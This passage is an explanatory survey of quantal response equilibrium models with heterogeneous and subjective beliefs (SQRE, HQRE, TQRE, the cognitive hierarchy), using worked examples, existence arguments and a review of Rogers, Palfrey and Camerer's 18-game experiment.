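In Liu and Maccheroni's model, by contrast, players know the distribution of private disturbances but have to work out how people with each disturbance will act.

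### Two Column players who choose opposite actions

Mistaken beliefs have a stronger effect when they differ between types in the same role. In the simplest case, each type has a point belief, meaning it is certain of the opponent's λ. The chain below begins with a Row player who chooses at random and so needs no belief.

| Type | λ this type thinks the opponent has | Probability of A expected from the opponent | Points by which A seems better than B | Probability of choosing A |
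|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column, λ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.500 | −20.0 | 0.018 |
| Row, λ = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 | −9.6 | 0.127 |
| Column, λ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.127 | 2.4 | 0.915 |

The Column player with λ = 0.2 expects Row to play A and B with equal probability. The prize of 60 then seems likely enough to make B look much better than A. The Row player with λ = 0.2 expects to face this Column player, who nearly always plays B, so Row mostly plays B to match. The Column player with λ = 1 expects to face this Row player, who plays A only 13 per cent of the time. This makes the prize too unlikely, so A looks slightly better than B, and with λ = 1 that small advantage is enough for Column to play A with probability 0.915.

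HQRE cannot produce this reversal because its Column players share one belief about Row and so agree on which action is better. Fitting both Column types in the table would require the payoff difference 10 − 60q to equal both −20 and +2.4, which is impossible under any distribution of λ.

The reversal can also make a more rational player earn less than a less rational one. Suppose that half of the Row players have λ = 0 and half have λ = 0.2, while the Column players are split evenly between 0.2 and 1. Row then plays A 31 per cent of the time on average, so B actually earns Column 8.8 points more than A. The Column player with λ = 0.2 averages 25.5 points a round, while the one with λ = 1 averages 17.6, less than the 21.3 they would earn by tossing a coin. Both have false beliefs about Row, but only the λ = 1 player's belief ranks the actions wrongly, and the high λ makes that player follow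 it closely.

This result depends on the true mix. If fewer than about 11 per cent of the Row players chose at random, A would be the better action for Column and the player with λ = 1 would earn more. In HQRE, by contrast, a higher λ brings a higher expected payoff whatever the mix. If the experimental subjects who respond most sharply to payoffs consistently earn less than others in the same role, that is evidence of false beliefs.

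Point beliefs can very closely approximate the smooth densities that the definition requires. If Row players all expect A with probability 0.018, their own probability of choosing A falls from 0.138 to 0.117 as λ rises from 0.19 to 0.21. A Column player whose belief about λ is a narrow bell curve around 0.2 will therefore expect A with a probability very close to 0.127. The approximation works as long as players with nearly the same λ have nearly the same beliefs.

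The reversal needs beliefs that depend on a player's own type, at least when there are only two players. This follows from a result in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) about two-player games in which chance determines each player's type. In these games, a player's payoff depends on both actions and the player's own type, but not on the opponent's type. If beliefs do not vary with a player's own type, letting the two players disagree about the distribution of types adds no new equilibrium strategies. Players already know their own type, so their beliefs about how it was drawn do not affect their choices. Replacing those beliefs with the opponent's therefore removes the disagreement without changing the equilibrium strategies.

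The same reasoning applies to λ. If all Row players share one belief about Column players, and all Column players share one belief about Row players, their strategies are those of an HQRE in an imaginary population that matches both beliefs. All types within a role then agree on which action is better. In the example with 80 per cent random players, the strategies are the same as the HQRE strategies of a population that is actually 80 per cent random, so the mistake is visible only in the averages.

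### Why Rogers and colleagues call it an equilibrium

Players in an SQRE can have wrong expectations about how others will play. Row players, for example, may expect A 40 per cent of the time and meet it 26 per cent of the time. People often think of an equilibrium as ruling out such surprises, but Rogers and colleagues defend the name "equilibrium" with a four-step argument that compares SQRE with Bayesian equilibrium.

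1. A player's λ is private information, like a bidder's valuation in an auction. If logit choice comes from private disturbances to payoffs, a logit QRE is already a Bayesian equilibrium.
2. In a game with private information, a strategy is a rule that tells each type what to do. In equilibrium, each type responds optimally to the other players' rules, given its own beliefs about their types. (In SQRE the logit response takes the place of the optimal one, unless one counts the disturbances as part of the payoffs.)
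3. These beliefs can depend on the type that holds them, and the standard definition does not require a common prior. Rogers and colleagues cite Geanakoplos (1994) on this point.
4. In an SQRE, the strategies are common knowledge and each type responds to them using its own belief. It is therefore an equilibrium in the same sense as a Bayesian equilibrium.

A common prior is a single probability distribution over all players' types, from which each player derives their beliefs by conditioning on their own type. Beliefs can therefore vary by type even under a common prior. For example, if careful people tended to be matched with careful opponents, a careful player would be right to expect a careful opponent.

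The beliefs in the reversal example have no common prior. Row's λ = 0.2 type is certain that Column also has λ = 0.2, so a common prior that gave this Row type positive probability would also have to give positive probability to the pair in which both players have λ = 0.2. But Column's λ = 0.2 type is certain that Row has λ = 0, so that pair must have probability zero.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is sound as a matter of terminology. Dekel and colleagues, who criticize this kind of equilibrium, note that Harsanyi defined Bayesian equilibrium both with a common prior and with differing priors. Goeree and colleagues likewise define a Bayesian quantal response equilibrium by the players' strategies and their beliefs given their own types, without requiring those beliefs to have a common source. In many applications economists assume a common prior, but they add it to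 the definition to get sharper predictions.

The argument does not explain how players could come to know one another's strategies. Theorists can define strategies as common knowledge, but experimental subjects have to learn them or work them out.

### How players could know the types but not the mix

Dekel and colleagues argue that this combination of knowledge and error is hard to justify. They wrote about Nash equilibrium with differing priors, not quantal responses, but the λ models have the structure they discuss. In their view, people reach an equilibrium by learning from repeated play. If people observe enough to learn the other players' strategies, those observations will usually also correct their beliefs about the distribution of types.

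One of their examples has three players. Chance picks L or R with equal probability, and only the first player sees which. This player earns 1 for naming the right letter, and so always names it. The other two players each choose between a safe action worth 3/4 and a bet. The second player's bet pays 1 if the first player names L, and the third player's bet pays 1 if the first player names R. The second player believes that L comes up 90 per cent of the time, and the third believes the same of R.

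Both take the bet, because each expects to win 0.9 on average. They agree on the first player's strategy and disagree only about how often each letter comes up, so this is an equilibrium without a common prior. No common prior could have led them both to bet, since L and R cannot both have a probability of 3/4 or more. Each bet actually pays 0.5 on average, so both players will switch to the safe action once they have watched the first player for a while. With three players, then, disagreement is enough to create new behaviour, even if nobody's belief depends on their own type.

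Dekel and colleagues use self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player does what is best given their beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. Beliefs about things that players never observe can still be false. Dekel and colleagues proved that if players see their opponents' actions after each round, and each player's payoff depends only on the actions and their own type, then the strategies in self-confirming equilibria are exactly the equilibrium strategies under the correct prior. For players who differ in λ, the equilibrium with the correct prior is HQRE.

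The running game satisfies these conditions even if the experimenter tells subjects only their own earnings. A Row player who chose A and received 20 points knows that Column chose A, and one who received 10 knows that Column chose B. The other payoffs also reveal the opponent's choice. In the reversal example, the Row player with λ = 0.2 expects Column to choose A about once in 56 rounds. If half the Column players have λ = 0.2 and half have λ = 1, this player will see A in nearly half the rounds, so the false belief is very unlikely to last beyond the first ten.

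SQRE assumes that players know the strategy, but they also could not learn it from play. They never see an opponent's λ, so they cannot observe how people with each λ behave. Rounds of anonymous play show only the average frequency of A, which SQRE allows players to get wrong.

Dekel and colleagues also argue that it is inconsistent to allow wrong beliefs about chance but not about players' strategies. If a player with no stake in the outcome replaced chance and picked the types with the same probabilities, everyone would have to know that player's strategy in equilibrium. A Row player in an SQRE could therefore be wrong about the mix of Column players if a random draw produced it, but not if an indifferent organiser picked the types. It is hard to see why this difference should matter to Row.

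They do describe conditions under which different types can keep different false beliefs. If each person's type is fixed, a person only experiences the game as that type, and the beliefs of different types need not be consistent with one another. In one example, a timid player stays out of a gamble that would pay off, never sees the opponent's action, and so never learns that it would pay off. A stable skill such as λ is a fixed type. But people who respond by the logit rule take every action now and then, so they would eventually try the gamble. λ types could keep false beliefs only if they played too few rounds to learn or received too little information after each one.

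Dekel and colleagues also concede that an equilibrium without a common prior may be sensible if players reach it by deliberation instead of learning. They are sympathetic to models with differing priors and object mainly to the uncritical use of Nash equilibrium in them. This matters because Rogers and colleagues have one-shot games in mind, where players can only deliberate. But Dekel and colleagues consider deliberation a weak defence of equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium can take a lot of computation and information, and if there are several, it is unclear how deliberation would lead everyone to the same one.

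These difficulties are more serious for some beliefs than for others. In the reversal example, deliberation is easy to imagine. The Column player with λ = 1 starts from a Row player who tosses a coin, works out what a Column player who expected this would do, then how Row would respond, and then what to choose. These three steps don't require solving simultaneous equations. The Column player does need to know that Row is mistaken about whom they are facing, but a player can think without contradiction that an opponent underestimates them.

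Other beliefs go round in a circle, and deliberation then has no obvious place to start. Suppose that both roles contain people with λ = 0.20 and λ = 0.21, who are nearly identical, and that they hold these point beliefs:

- Row players with 0.20 expect a Column player with 0.20.
- Column players with 0.20 expect a Row player with 0.21.
- Row players with 0.21 expect a Column player with 0.21.
- Column players with 0.21 expect a Row player with 0.20.

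This example has at least three equilibria. In one, Row players with a λ of 0.20 choose A 12 per cent of the time and those with a λ of 0.21 choose it 64 per cent of the time. In another, the figures are 66 and 11 per cent. In the third, both groups choose A about a quarter of the time. The running game has a single HQRE for any distribution of λ, so the extra equilibria come entirely from the beliefs. Players cannot tell from the payoffs which equilibrium the others expect, yet SQRE assumes that they all know.

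The objection is therefore strong for experienced players who can see each other's choices, and HQRE is the more natural model for them. It is weaker for people playing a game for the first time, provided their chain of beliefs ends with someone whose behaviour needs no explanation. Many versions of SQRE that economists use have this feature.

Goeree and Louis raise a different objection, which also applies to first encounters. They regard assumptions about what players believe about each other's rationality parameters as ad hoc. The definition of SQRE does not specify where these beliefs come from and leaves them almost unrestricted. Rogers and colleagues acknowledge this and say that precision requires further restrictions, preferably ones with empirical support.

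### Whether an SQRE always exists

Rogers and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in two special cases, HQRE and truncated quantal response equilibrium (TQRE). In TQRE, players ignore all types above some limit that depends on their own λ. Rogers and colleagues state no existence theorem for SQRE in general, and there appears to be no published proof.

The proof for HQRE relies on all players expecting the same average choice probabilities, so it does not extend directly to SQRE, where each of infinitely many types can expect different averages. For TQRE, Rogers and colleagues instead represent a player's behaviour as a joint distribution over types and actions, a method they adapt from Milgrom and Weber's (1985) work on games with private information. The TQRE proof uses the fact that the limit on the types a player considers varies continuously with the player's own λ.

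A general result nevertheless follows from standard mathematics if beliefs have densities, as the definition requires, and these densities depend measurably on the player's own λ. Any belief rule of practical interest meets this second, technical condition. The proof treats two strategies as close if their averages are close under every fixed density of λ. With this notion of closeness, the set of all possible strategies is convex and compact.

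If the other players' strategies change slightly in this sense, each type's expectation also changes only slightly, because it is an average under a fixed density, the type's belief. Each type's expected payoffs and logit response then change only slightly too, as does the average of those responses under any density. The map from strategies to logit responses is therefore continuous, and the Schauder–Tychonoff theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to spaces of functions, guarantees a fixed point, which is an SQRE.

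If there are only finitely many types, as in the examples above, the strategies are a finite list of numbers, and Brouwer's theorem is enough to prove that an equilibrium exists, even for point beliefs. Equilibria therefore exist in the special cases as well as in the general model. The special cases' restrictions matter because they determine which equilibria are possible, and without them SQRE makes few definite predictions.

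## Ways of restricting subjective beliefs, from self-centred players to the cognitive hierarchy

Economists have restricted beliefs in SQRE in several ways. Under one rule, players assume that everyone else is like themselves. Under another, each player guesses the opponent's λ, and the guess can differ from the player's own λ. A third rule produces TQRE, in which players ignore everyone whose λ is above some limit. In an extreme case, TQRE becomes the cognitive hierarchy model, which economists had developed separately to describe people who think only a few steps ahead.

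### Players who think everyone is like themselves

A self-centred player is certain that the opponent has the same λ and is self-centred too. A player with λ = 0.2 therefore plays as in an ordinary logit QRE where both players have λ = 0.2, and the same holds for every other value of λ. The rule adds no parameters, since a player's λ determines their belief. A researcher can predict average behaviour by averaging the ordinary QRE probabilities over the true distribution of λ.

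In the earlier example, half the players in each role have λ = 0 and half have λ = 0.2. If they are self-centred, Row players with λ = 0.2 choose A with probability 0.262 and Column players with λ = 0.2 do so with probability 0.241, as in the QRE. Averaging these with the λ = 0 players, who choose at random, gives 0.381 for Row and 0.371 for Column, compared with 0.397 and 0.280 in HQRE. Column changes more because its λ = 0.2 players don't account for the half of Row players who choose at random. They think B is better than A by 5.7 points when it is actually better by 12.9, so they choose A 24 per cent of the time instead of 6.

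Self-centred types can disagree about which action is better, though not in the running game, where B is at least as good as A for both roles in every QRE. Suppose Row's payoff for matching on A rises from 20 to 40. Row players with λ = 0.02 expect Column to play A about 39 per cent of the time, so they think A is better and choose it 53 per cent of the time. Row players with λ = 1 expect Column to play A 21 per cent of the time, so they think B is better and choose A 19 per cent of the time.

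McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber used self-centred beliefs in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*. Their model fit the data significantly better when λ could differ between players, perhaps partly because payoff magnitude had only weak effects in those data. If every payoff in the running game doubles, Row's average probability of A falls by 3 percentage points in the self-centred population, compared with 8 in HQRE and 11 when everyone has λ = 0.1. Column's rises by 4 points, however, so the effect does not disappear. The better fit is evidence that people differ, but it provides little evidence about what they believe. Testing the belief rule would require comparing the self-centred model with HQRE.

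The rule also implies that people with a low λ underestimate the rationality of others and people with a high λ overestimate it. If most subjects underestimate their opponents, the self-centred rule cannot fully explain their beliefs.

### A separate guess about the opponent

Georg Weizsäcker's *Ignoring the rationality of others* (2003) tests whether players underestimate their opponents' λ. Each player has two parameters, their own λ and the λ they attribute to the opponent. The attributed λ is still a single value, but it no longer has to equal the player's own. If the two are equal, the player is self-centred, and if everyone also has the same λ, the model is an ordinary QRE.

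The λ that a player attributes to an opponent is not enough to determine a choice, because the imagined opponent also needs a belief about the player's λ. In the following example, everyone's true λ is 0.2, and the imagined opponent correctly believes the player's λ is 0.2.

| λ that everyone attributes to the opponent | Row's probability of A | Column's probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.262 | 0.241 |
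| 0.05 | 0.362 | 0.062 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.018 |

When the attributed λ is 0.05, Row players expect Column to choose A 36 per cent of the time, but Column does so 6 per cent of the time. Row players therefore see only a small advantage in B. Column players overestimate how often Row will play A, so they overestimate their chance of winning the prize of 60 and pursue it more eagerly.

An analyst who assumed correct beliefs and fitted a separate λ to each role would estimate 0.065 for Row and 0.23 for Column, although everyone has λ = 0.2. In a single game with two actions, the analyst could not detect the mistake from choices alone. The log odds equal λ times the perceived payoff difference, so a careful player who sees a small advantage can choose with the same probabilities as a careless player who sees a large one. With three or more actions, the ratio of two log odds depends on beliefs but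 not on λ, so choices can begin to separate beliefs from λ. Having the same people play several games also helps.

Weizsäcker estimated two models of this kind on three experimental data sets, letting both parameters vary across subjects. On average, subjects played as if they significantly underestimated their opponent's rationality. This is evidence against QRE and HQRE, in which players are right about others on average, and against purely self-centred beliefs.

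The words "as if" are needed because the estimates come from choices, and a person may understand the opponent well when asked but give the opponent little thought when choosing. In *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker had subjects play 14 games with three actions each and also state what they expected their opponents to do. The stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than the actions. An apparent underestimate in choice data may therefore describe how people choose better than what they would say they believe.

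### Leaving out the more rational types

Rogers and colleagues write the limit in TQRE as θ(λ), where λ is the player's own. The player assigns no probability to types above this limit but has correct beliefs about the relative numbers of the types below it. If F is the true cumulative distribution of the opponent's λ, so that F(x) is the share of people with λ no greater than x, a player with λ_k > 0 believes that this share is

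F(x) / F(θ(λ_k)) for x up to θ(λ_k), and 1 for any larger x.

Dividing by F(θ(λ_k)) redistributes the probability of the excluded types over the remaining types in proportion to their true frequencies. Suppose that λ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.4 and that θ(λ) = λ. A player with λ = 0.1 then believes that everyone else's λ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. This player assigns zero probability to the more rational types, who make up three quarters of the population.

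Rogers and colleagues describe θ as the limit of a player's imagination. They require it to rise continuously with λ and never to exceed some fixed multiple of λ, so players with λ near zero see everybody else as nearly random. Rogers and colleagues call players self-limited if θ(λ) is no greater than λ, which means the players cannot imagine anyone more rational than themselves. The definition also allows values such as θ(λ) = 2λ, which would let players imagine people somewhat more rational than they are. As θ grows without bound, players take everyone into account and TQRE becomes HQRE.

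Rogers and colleagues offer three reasons for truncating beliefs from above. One is that players with a low λ who could imagine more rational players, and work out what they do, would generally want to copy them. This makes most sense if λ measures skill and the game is symmetric, so that both players have the same choices. In the running game, Row can work out what a clever Column player does and respond to it, but this doesn't give Row a choice to copy. And if a player's low λ reflects strong private motives instead of mistakes, the player has no mistakes to correct by copying.

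They also cite evidence from psychology that people are overconfident about their relative skill. That evidence supports the direction of the error more than its size. People who overrate themselves may still know that some others are better, but with θ(λ) = λ even one of the least skilled players believes that no one is better.

The remaining reason is that thinking takes effort. One participant quoted by Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022) said, "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum." The more types a player considers, the more there is to calculate, while the benefit of considering still more types is likely to fall as λ rises. Players may therefore ignore information that is hard to process if they lose little by doing so.

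Step-by-step models assume that each player believes others reason to a strictly lower level, which Halevy and colleagues consider critical to making these models usable. The assumption is also restrictive, because the cognitive hierarchy has no type who believes that an opponent reasons further. A chess novice facing a grandmaster, for example, knows that the grandmaster sees further but cannot work out what the grandmaster sees. TQRE can allow this belief by setting θ above λ, but it then assumes that the novice can calculate how the grandmaster behaves.

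A TQRE exists in every finite game. In many versions, it is also much easier to justify than an SQRE in general. If each type considers only lower types, a player can start with people who choose at random, work out what the next type does, and continue upwards. Players don't need to know the strategies of types they believe don't exist. The circular beliefs that can give SQRE several equilibria can't arise either, because every chain of beliefs leads down to the random type.

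Rogers and colleagues assume that players know the correct proportions of the types below their limit, but do not explain how players learn them. Players could hardly learn them by watching many rounds of play, because those rounds would include choices by the types they leave out of their beliefs.

### Three types in the running game

If a third of the people in each role have λ = 0, a third have λ = 0.2 and a third have λ = 0.4, and everyone considers only types with a lower λ than their own, we can calculate the equilibrium in a few lines of arithmetic.

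Players with λ = 0 choose A half the time. Those with λ = 0.2 believe that everyone else chooses at random. A Row player with this belief expects the same payoff from both actions, so chooses A with probability 0.5. A Column player expects 20 points more from B, so chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(4)) = 0.018.

Players with λ = 0.4 believe that half of their opponents have λ = 0 and half have λ = 0.2. Row therefore expects Column to play A with probability (0.5 + 0.018)/2 = 0.259. B then seems better by 4.8 points, so Row plays A with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.4 × 4.8)) = 0.127. Column expects both kinds of Row player to choose A half the time, so B again seems better by 20 points, and Column plays A with probability 1/(1 + exp(8)), or 0.0003.

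| | Row's belief about Column's A | Row's A | Column's belief about Row's A | Column's A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | not needed | 0.500 | not needed | 0.500 |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.018 |
| λ = 0.4 | 0.259 | 0.127 | 0.500 | 0.0003 |
| Average in TQRE | | 0.376 | | 0.173 |
| Average in HQRE | 0.243 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.243 |

Compared with HQRE, truncated beliefs lead Row to play A more often and Column to play it less often. Attributing too low a λ to the opponent had the same effect in the earlier example. The Row players with λ = 0.2 respond to payoffs, but they behave exactly like random players because they expect the same payoff from each action.

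According to Rogers and colleagues, players with a higher λ have more accurate expectations, meaning that their beliefs about the distribution of types are closer to the truth. Their expectations about choices are not always more accurate. Row's expectation moves from 0.5 at λ = 0.2 to 0.259 at λ = 0.4, closer to the true average of 0.173. But Column expects 0.5 at both values, while the true average is 0.376, because the one additional type that Column knows about at λ = 0.4 acts like the random type.

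The example partly supports the argument about the effort of thinking. If nobody else changed, a single Row player with λ = 0.2 who learned the true average would gain 1.9 points a round, while one with λ = 0.4 would gain only 0.4. But a Column player with λ = 0.2 would lose 0.7 points a round by learning the truth. A false belief can help players who respond noisily if it exaggerates a real difference. Here it exaggerates the advantage of B, so the player chooses B, the better action, more often.

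### Thinking in steps

In the cognitive hierarchy, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, players differ in how many steps they think instead of in λ. Level 0 players choose at random. Everyone else chooses a best response to a mixture of lower levels. If f(h) is the true share of level h, a level k player believes that the share of each lower level h is

f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)),

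and that nobody is at level k or above. Level 1 thinks that everyone is random, level 2 thinks that others are at level 0 or 1, and so on. If several actions are equally good, the player chooses among them with equal probability. Camerer, Ho and Chong assumed that the levels follow a Poisson distribution, so one number, the mean τ, describes the whole population. They estimated it from more than 100 games.

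In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong divide the usual idea of equilibrium into three assumptions. Players form beliefs by thinking about what others might do, choose the best response to those beliefs, and adjust both until they are consistent with each other. Of the last two assumptions, the cognitive hierarchy drops only consistency, QRE drops only best response, and TQRE drops both, though its players still know how the types they consider behave.

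The older level-k models use a simpler belief rule, in which each player above level 0 responds only to the level just below their own. Georganas, Healy and Weber observe that a person's level in such a model measures their own sophistication or, more precisely, what they believe about their opponents' sophistication. Someone capable of ten steps of reasoning should stop after one if they think the opponent is choosing at random. Shuige Liu and Gabriel Ziegler develop this idea in *Reasoning About Bounded Reasoning*, where a player who believes that others' reasoning is limited can rationally stop after a few steps.

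The two belief rules produce different behaviour in the running game. Under the level-k rule, Column chooses B at level 1, Row matches it at level 2, and Column switches to A at level 3. This is the same chain as in the SQRE example, where two Column players preferred opposite actions, but without the noise.

In a cognitive hierarchy, the level 3 Column player also takes into account the Row players at levels 0 and 1, who choose A half the time. A is better for Column only if Row plays it less than one sixth of the time, so levels 0 and 1 together would have to make up less than a third of the Row players Column expects to face. If levels follow a Poisson distribution, no Column player believes this unless τ is above about 2.3. At τ = 1.5, the value Camerer and colleagues recommended, every Column player above level 0 chooses B. On average, Row plays A 28 per cent of the time and Column plays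 it 11 per cent of the time.

### How TQRE approaches the cognitive hierarchy

The beliefs of a self-limited TQRE player already resemble those of a cognitive hierarchy player. Both weight the types below them in the correct proportions and ignore the types above. Two differences remain: TQRE types are values of λ on a continuous scale rather than separate levels, and TQRE players make errors, while in the hierarchy only level 0 players choose at random.

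Rogers and colleagues remove the first difference by giving a level k player λ = kγ, where k = 0, 1, 2, and so on, and γ is the step size. The limit is θ(λ) = λ × k/(k + 1), which falls between a player's own λ and the one just below it, so each player considers all lower levels but not their own. At k = 2, for example, the limit is 4γ/3, which lies between γ and 2γ. The three types worked out above are a case with γ = 0.2, except that they have equal shares instead of a Poisson distribution.

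Rogers and colleagues remove the second difference by increasing γ while keeping the share of each level fixed. Every positive λ then grows without bound, and errors become rare at every level except 0. They prove that, for almost all finite games, the average choice probabilities in this version of TQRE approach those in the cognitive hierarchy.

The proof goes level by level, starting with level-0 players, who play identically in both models. Level-1 players believe in both models that everyone else is at level 0, so they assign the same expected payoffs to their actions in both. As γ grows, their logit response puts almost all the probability on the better action, as the cognitive hierarchy predicts.

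Level 2 players believe that levels 0 and 1 occur in the same proportions in both models, but at any finite γ the level 1 players in TQRE still make a few errors. Level 2 players take these errors into account, so their expected payoffs differ slightly from those in the cognitive hierarchy. If one action is strictly best for level 2 in the hierarchy, it is also best in TQRE once γ is large enough to make this difference sufficiently small. At still larger γ, level 2 players choose that action almost every time. The same argument applies to each higher level.

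There are infinitely many levels, and there may be no single γ large enough for all of them. But very few players are at the high levels. With τ = 1.5, fewer than one in a thousand is above level 6. The proof works by choosing, for any desired accuracy, a level above which too few players remain to matter, and then a γ large enough for every level up to it. Since each level depends only on lower ones, the equilibrium at each γ is unique, so we don't have to ask which equilibrium approaches the hierarchy.

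With the three equal groups in the running game, the approach is quick.

| γ | Level 2 Row's probability of A | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.443 | 0.481 | 0.296 |
| 0.1 | 0.318 | 0.439 | 0.212 |
| 0.2 | 0.127 | 0.376 | 0.173 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.336 | 0.167 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

The theorem is limited to "almost all" games because its proof assumes that every level above 0 has a single best action. A tie requires the payoffs to satisfy an exact equation, so almost any small change in them breaks the tie. Games with ties therefore have zero volume in the space of possible payoffs, even when all levels are counted together. However, experimenters don't choose payoffs at random, and round, symmetric numbers often produce ties. In the running game, for example, a level 1 Row player is exactly indifferent between A and B.

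In this game TQRE still approaches the hierarchy, because the level 1 Row player chooses A half the time at every γ and the hierarchy also assumes an even split. With logit responses and ties split evenly, the same result holds in all finite games. Suppose that two actions tie for level 2 in the hierarchy. At a finite γ, level 1's errors may make one of them slightly better. But those errors shrink exponentially as γ grows, while level 2's λ grows only in proportion to γ, so the product of λ and the payoff difference goes to zero and the logit response approaches an even split. If errors shrank only in proportion to 1/λ, as they do with some heavy-tailed disturbances, the product might not vanish and the limit could be different.

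Near a tie, though, the two models' predictions can differ widely at any realistic γ. Suppose Row's payoff for matching on A is 20.01 instead of 20. In the hierarchy, the level 1 Row player now always chooses A, and Row's average rises from 0.333 to 0.5. In TQRE with γ = 0.2, the average stays at 0.376 to three decimal places. The level 1 player's λ would have to be almost 600 for them to choose A 95 per cent of the time. A hundredth of a point is unlikely to change how people play, so noisy choice makes TQRE more credible here.

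### How the models are related

Rogers and colleagues arrange these models in a family tree with SQRE at the top. Truncating beliefs gives TQRE, which has two branches. On one, TQRE becomes HQRE as θ grows without bound, and HQRE becomes ordinary QRE if everyone has the same λ. On the other, λ takes evenly spaced values, and as the spacing grows without bound, TQRE becomes the standard cognitive hierarchy if levels follow a Poisson distribution. Restricting SQRE to self-centred or point beliefs gives further special cases.

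| Model | What players believe about others | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred SQRE | Everyone has my λ | Logit response |
| Point beliefs | Everyone has one λ, which may differ from mine | Logit response |
| TQRE | The true distribution of λ, up to my limit | Logit response |
| HQRE | The true distribution of λ | Logit response |
| QRE | Everyone has the same λ, which is correct | Logit response |
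| Cognitive hierarchy | The true distribution of levels below mine | Best response, except level 0 |
| Level-k, simplest version | Everyone is one level below me | Best response, except level 0 |

Small changes in θ can turn one kind of model into another. If θ(λ) = λ, players recognise others at their own level, and a researcher has to solve for a fixed point instead of working upwards from level 0. If γ also goes to infinity, level 1 players best respond to a mixture of random players and other level 1 players. If each player strictly prefers their equilibrium action and there are few enough random players, this gives a "noisy Nash" model, in which some people play the Nash equilibrium and the rest choose at random.

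Because TQRE contains QRE and the cognitive hierarchy as special or limiting cases, researchers can use data to choose between them, as Rogers and colleagues did with choices in 18 games. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, made a broader comparison using ten published data sets. They estimated each model on part of the data and scored its predictions on the rest, so that overfitting would not improve its score. Their main comparison covered QRE, level-k, the cognitive hierarchy, noisy introspection and quantal level-k, a model that Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson published in 1994.

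Quantal level-k has three levels, which respond noisily. Levels 1 and 2 can have different values of λ, and level 2 can be wrong about level 1's λ. The model therefore combines limited steps of thinking with Weizsäcker's kind of point belief. It predicted best overall, and best or nearly best on each data set. Wright and Leyton-Brown then tried a range of variants, and a quantal cognitive hierarchy with only two parameters predicted even better. They concluded that noisy choice and limited thinking seem to be independent, and that a model needs both.

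This supports the general idea behind TQRE, though the comparison did not include the models of Rogers and colleagues or Weizsäcker. It also raises a doubt about TQRE's use of the same λ to determine both how carefully people choose and how much of the population they can imagine. If the two abilities are separate, some people should calculate their own payoffs precisely but assume that opponents choose at random. Point beliefs and quantal level-k allow for such people, but TQRE in its usual form does not if the population contains many types with intermediate values of λ.

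A model can also predict well even if its account of beliefs is wrong. The estimated parameters of quantal level-k did not fit their intended economic meaning. For the cognitive hierarchy, Wright and Leyton-Brown put τ between 0.51 and 0.59 with 99 per cent confidence, far below the recommended 1.5. A value of 0.55 would mean that 58 per cent of people choose at random without considering their payoffs. A likelier explanation is that only level 0 players can make errors in the cognitive hierarchy, so their estimated number is inflated by everyone else's errors.

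Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt's noisy introspection model, from 2004, does not divide players into types. All players reason about what the opponent will do, what the opponent thinks they will do, and so on, with more noise at each step. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a version in which the player chooses with λ, imagines the opponent choosing with λ/t, imagines the opponent imagining them with λ/t², and so on, where t is greater than 1. Far enough along this chain, behaviour is almost random whatever the starting point, so the model makes a unique prediction. In the running game, with λ = 0.2 and t = 2, Row plays A with probability 0.19 and Column plays A with probability 0.07. Row expects Column to play A with probability 0.14, twice the true figure. As in TQRE, players underestimate how sharply others respond, but everyone in a role makes the same mistake, so the model does not explain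 differences between individuals.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used TQRE to score the choices of 22 language models in 13 games in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*. They interpret τ as a model's average level of reasoning and γ, which multiplies that level to give λ, as the influence of the game's context. For Rogers and colleagues, γ is only the distance between neighbouring values of λ.

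## The experiment of Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer on choices in 18 games

Rogers and colleagues ran an experiment to compare QRE, HQRE, TQRE and the cognitive hierarchy on the same choices. Seventy-four undergraduates at Caltech and UCLA took part in April 2004 in four sessions of 16 to 20 people. They played 17 matrix games once each and a betting game for 25 rounds. Two sessions began with the matrix games and two with the betting game. After every decision, a computer matched the subjects at random with anonymous partners. Each point was worth one cent, and subjects earned an average of $7.50 in the matrix games and $8.95 in the betting game, plus $5 for turning up. A technical fault lost one session's choices in three of the matrix games, leaving 1,210 choices in the matrix games and 1,850 in the betting game.

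Twelve of the matrix games are symmetric three-action games from Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson's 1995 experiment on step-by-step reasoning. Rogers and colleagues chose them partly because many of the original subjects had played Nash strategies that such reasoning does not lead to, and rescaled the payoffs to remove eye-catching numbers such as 0 and 100. In four other games, the same action appears twice under different labels, which creates a problem for the logit rule. The remaining matrix game is "unprofitable", meaning that players can guarantee themselves their equilibrium payoff with strategies that do not form an equilibrium.

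### Fitting and comparing the models

Rogers and colleagues estimated every model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the subjects' choices most probable under the model. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to those choices. Because this product is tiny, researchers usually report the negative of its logarithm, and a lower value means a better fit.

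Suppose ten people play Row in the running game and four choose A, while ten people play Column and two choose A. Random choice gives a negative log likelihood of 13.9. The QRE probabilities give 12.0 at λ = 0.05, 11.8 at λ = 0.1 and 12.2 at λ = 0.2, so the best estimate of λ is close to 0.1.

This method requires solving for the equilibrium at each λ. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) compares it with a shortcut that treats the observed choice frequencies as the players' beliefs and fits logit responses to the resulting expected payoffs. The shortcut is much faster but gives systematically different estimates, especially in games whose equilibria involve randomising. The shortcut also assumes correct beliefs, so it is unsuitable for TQRE.

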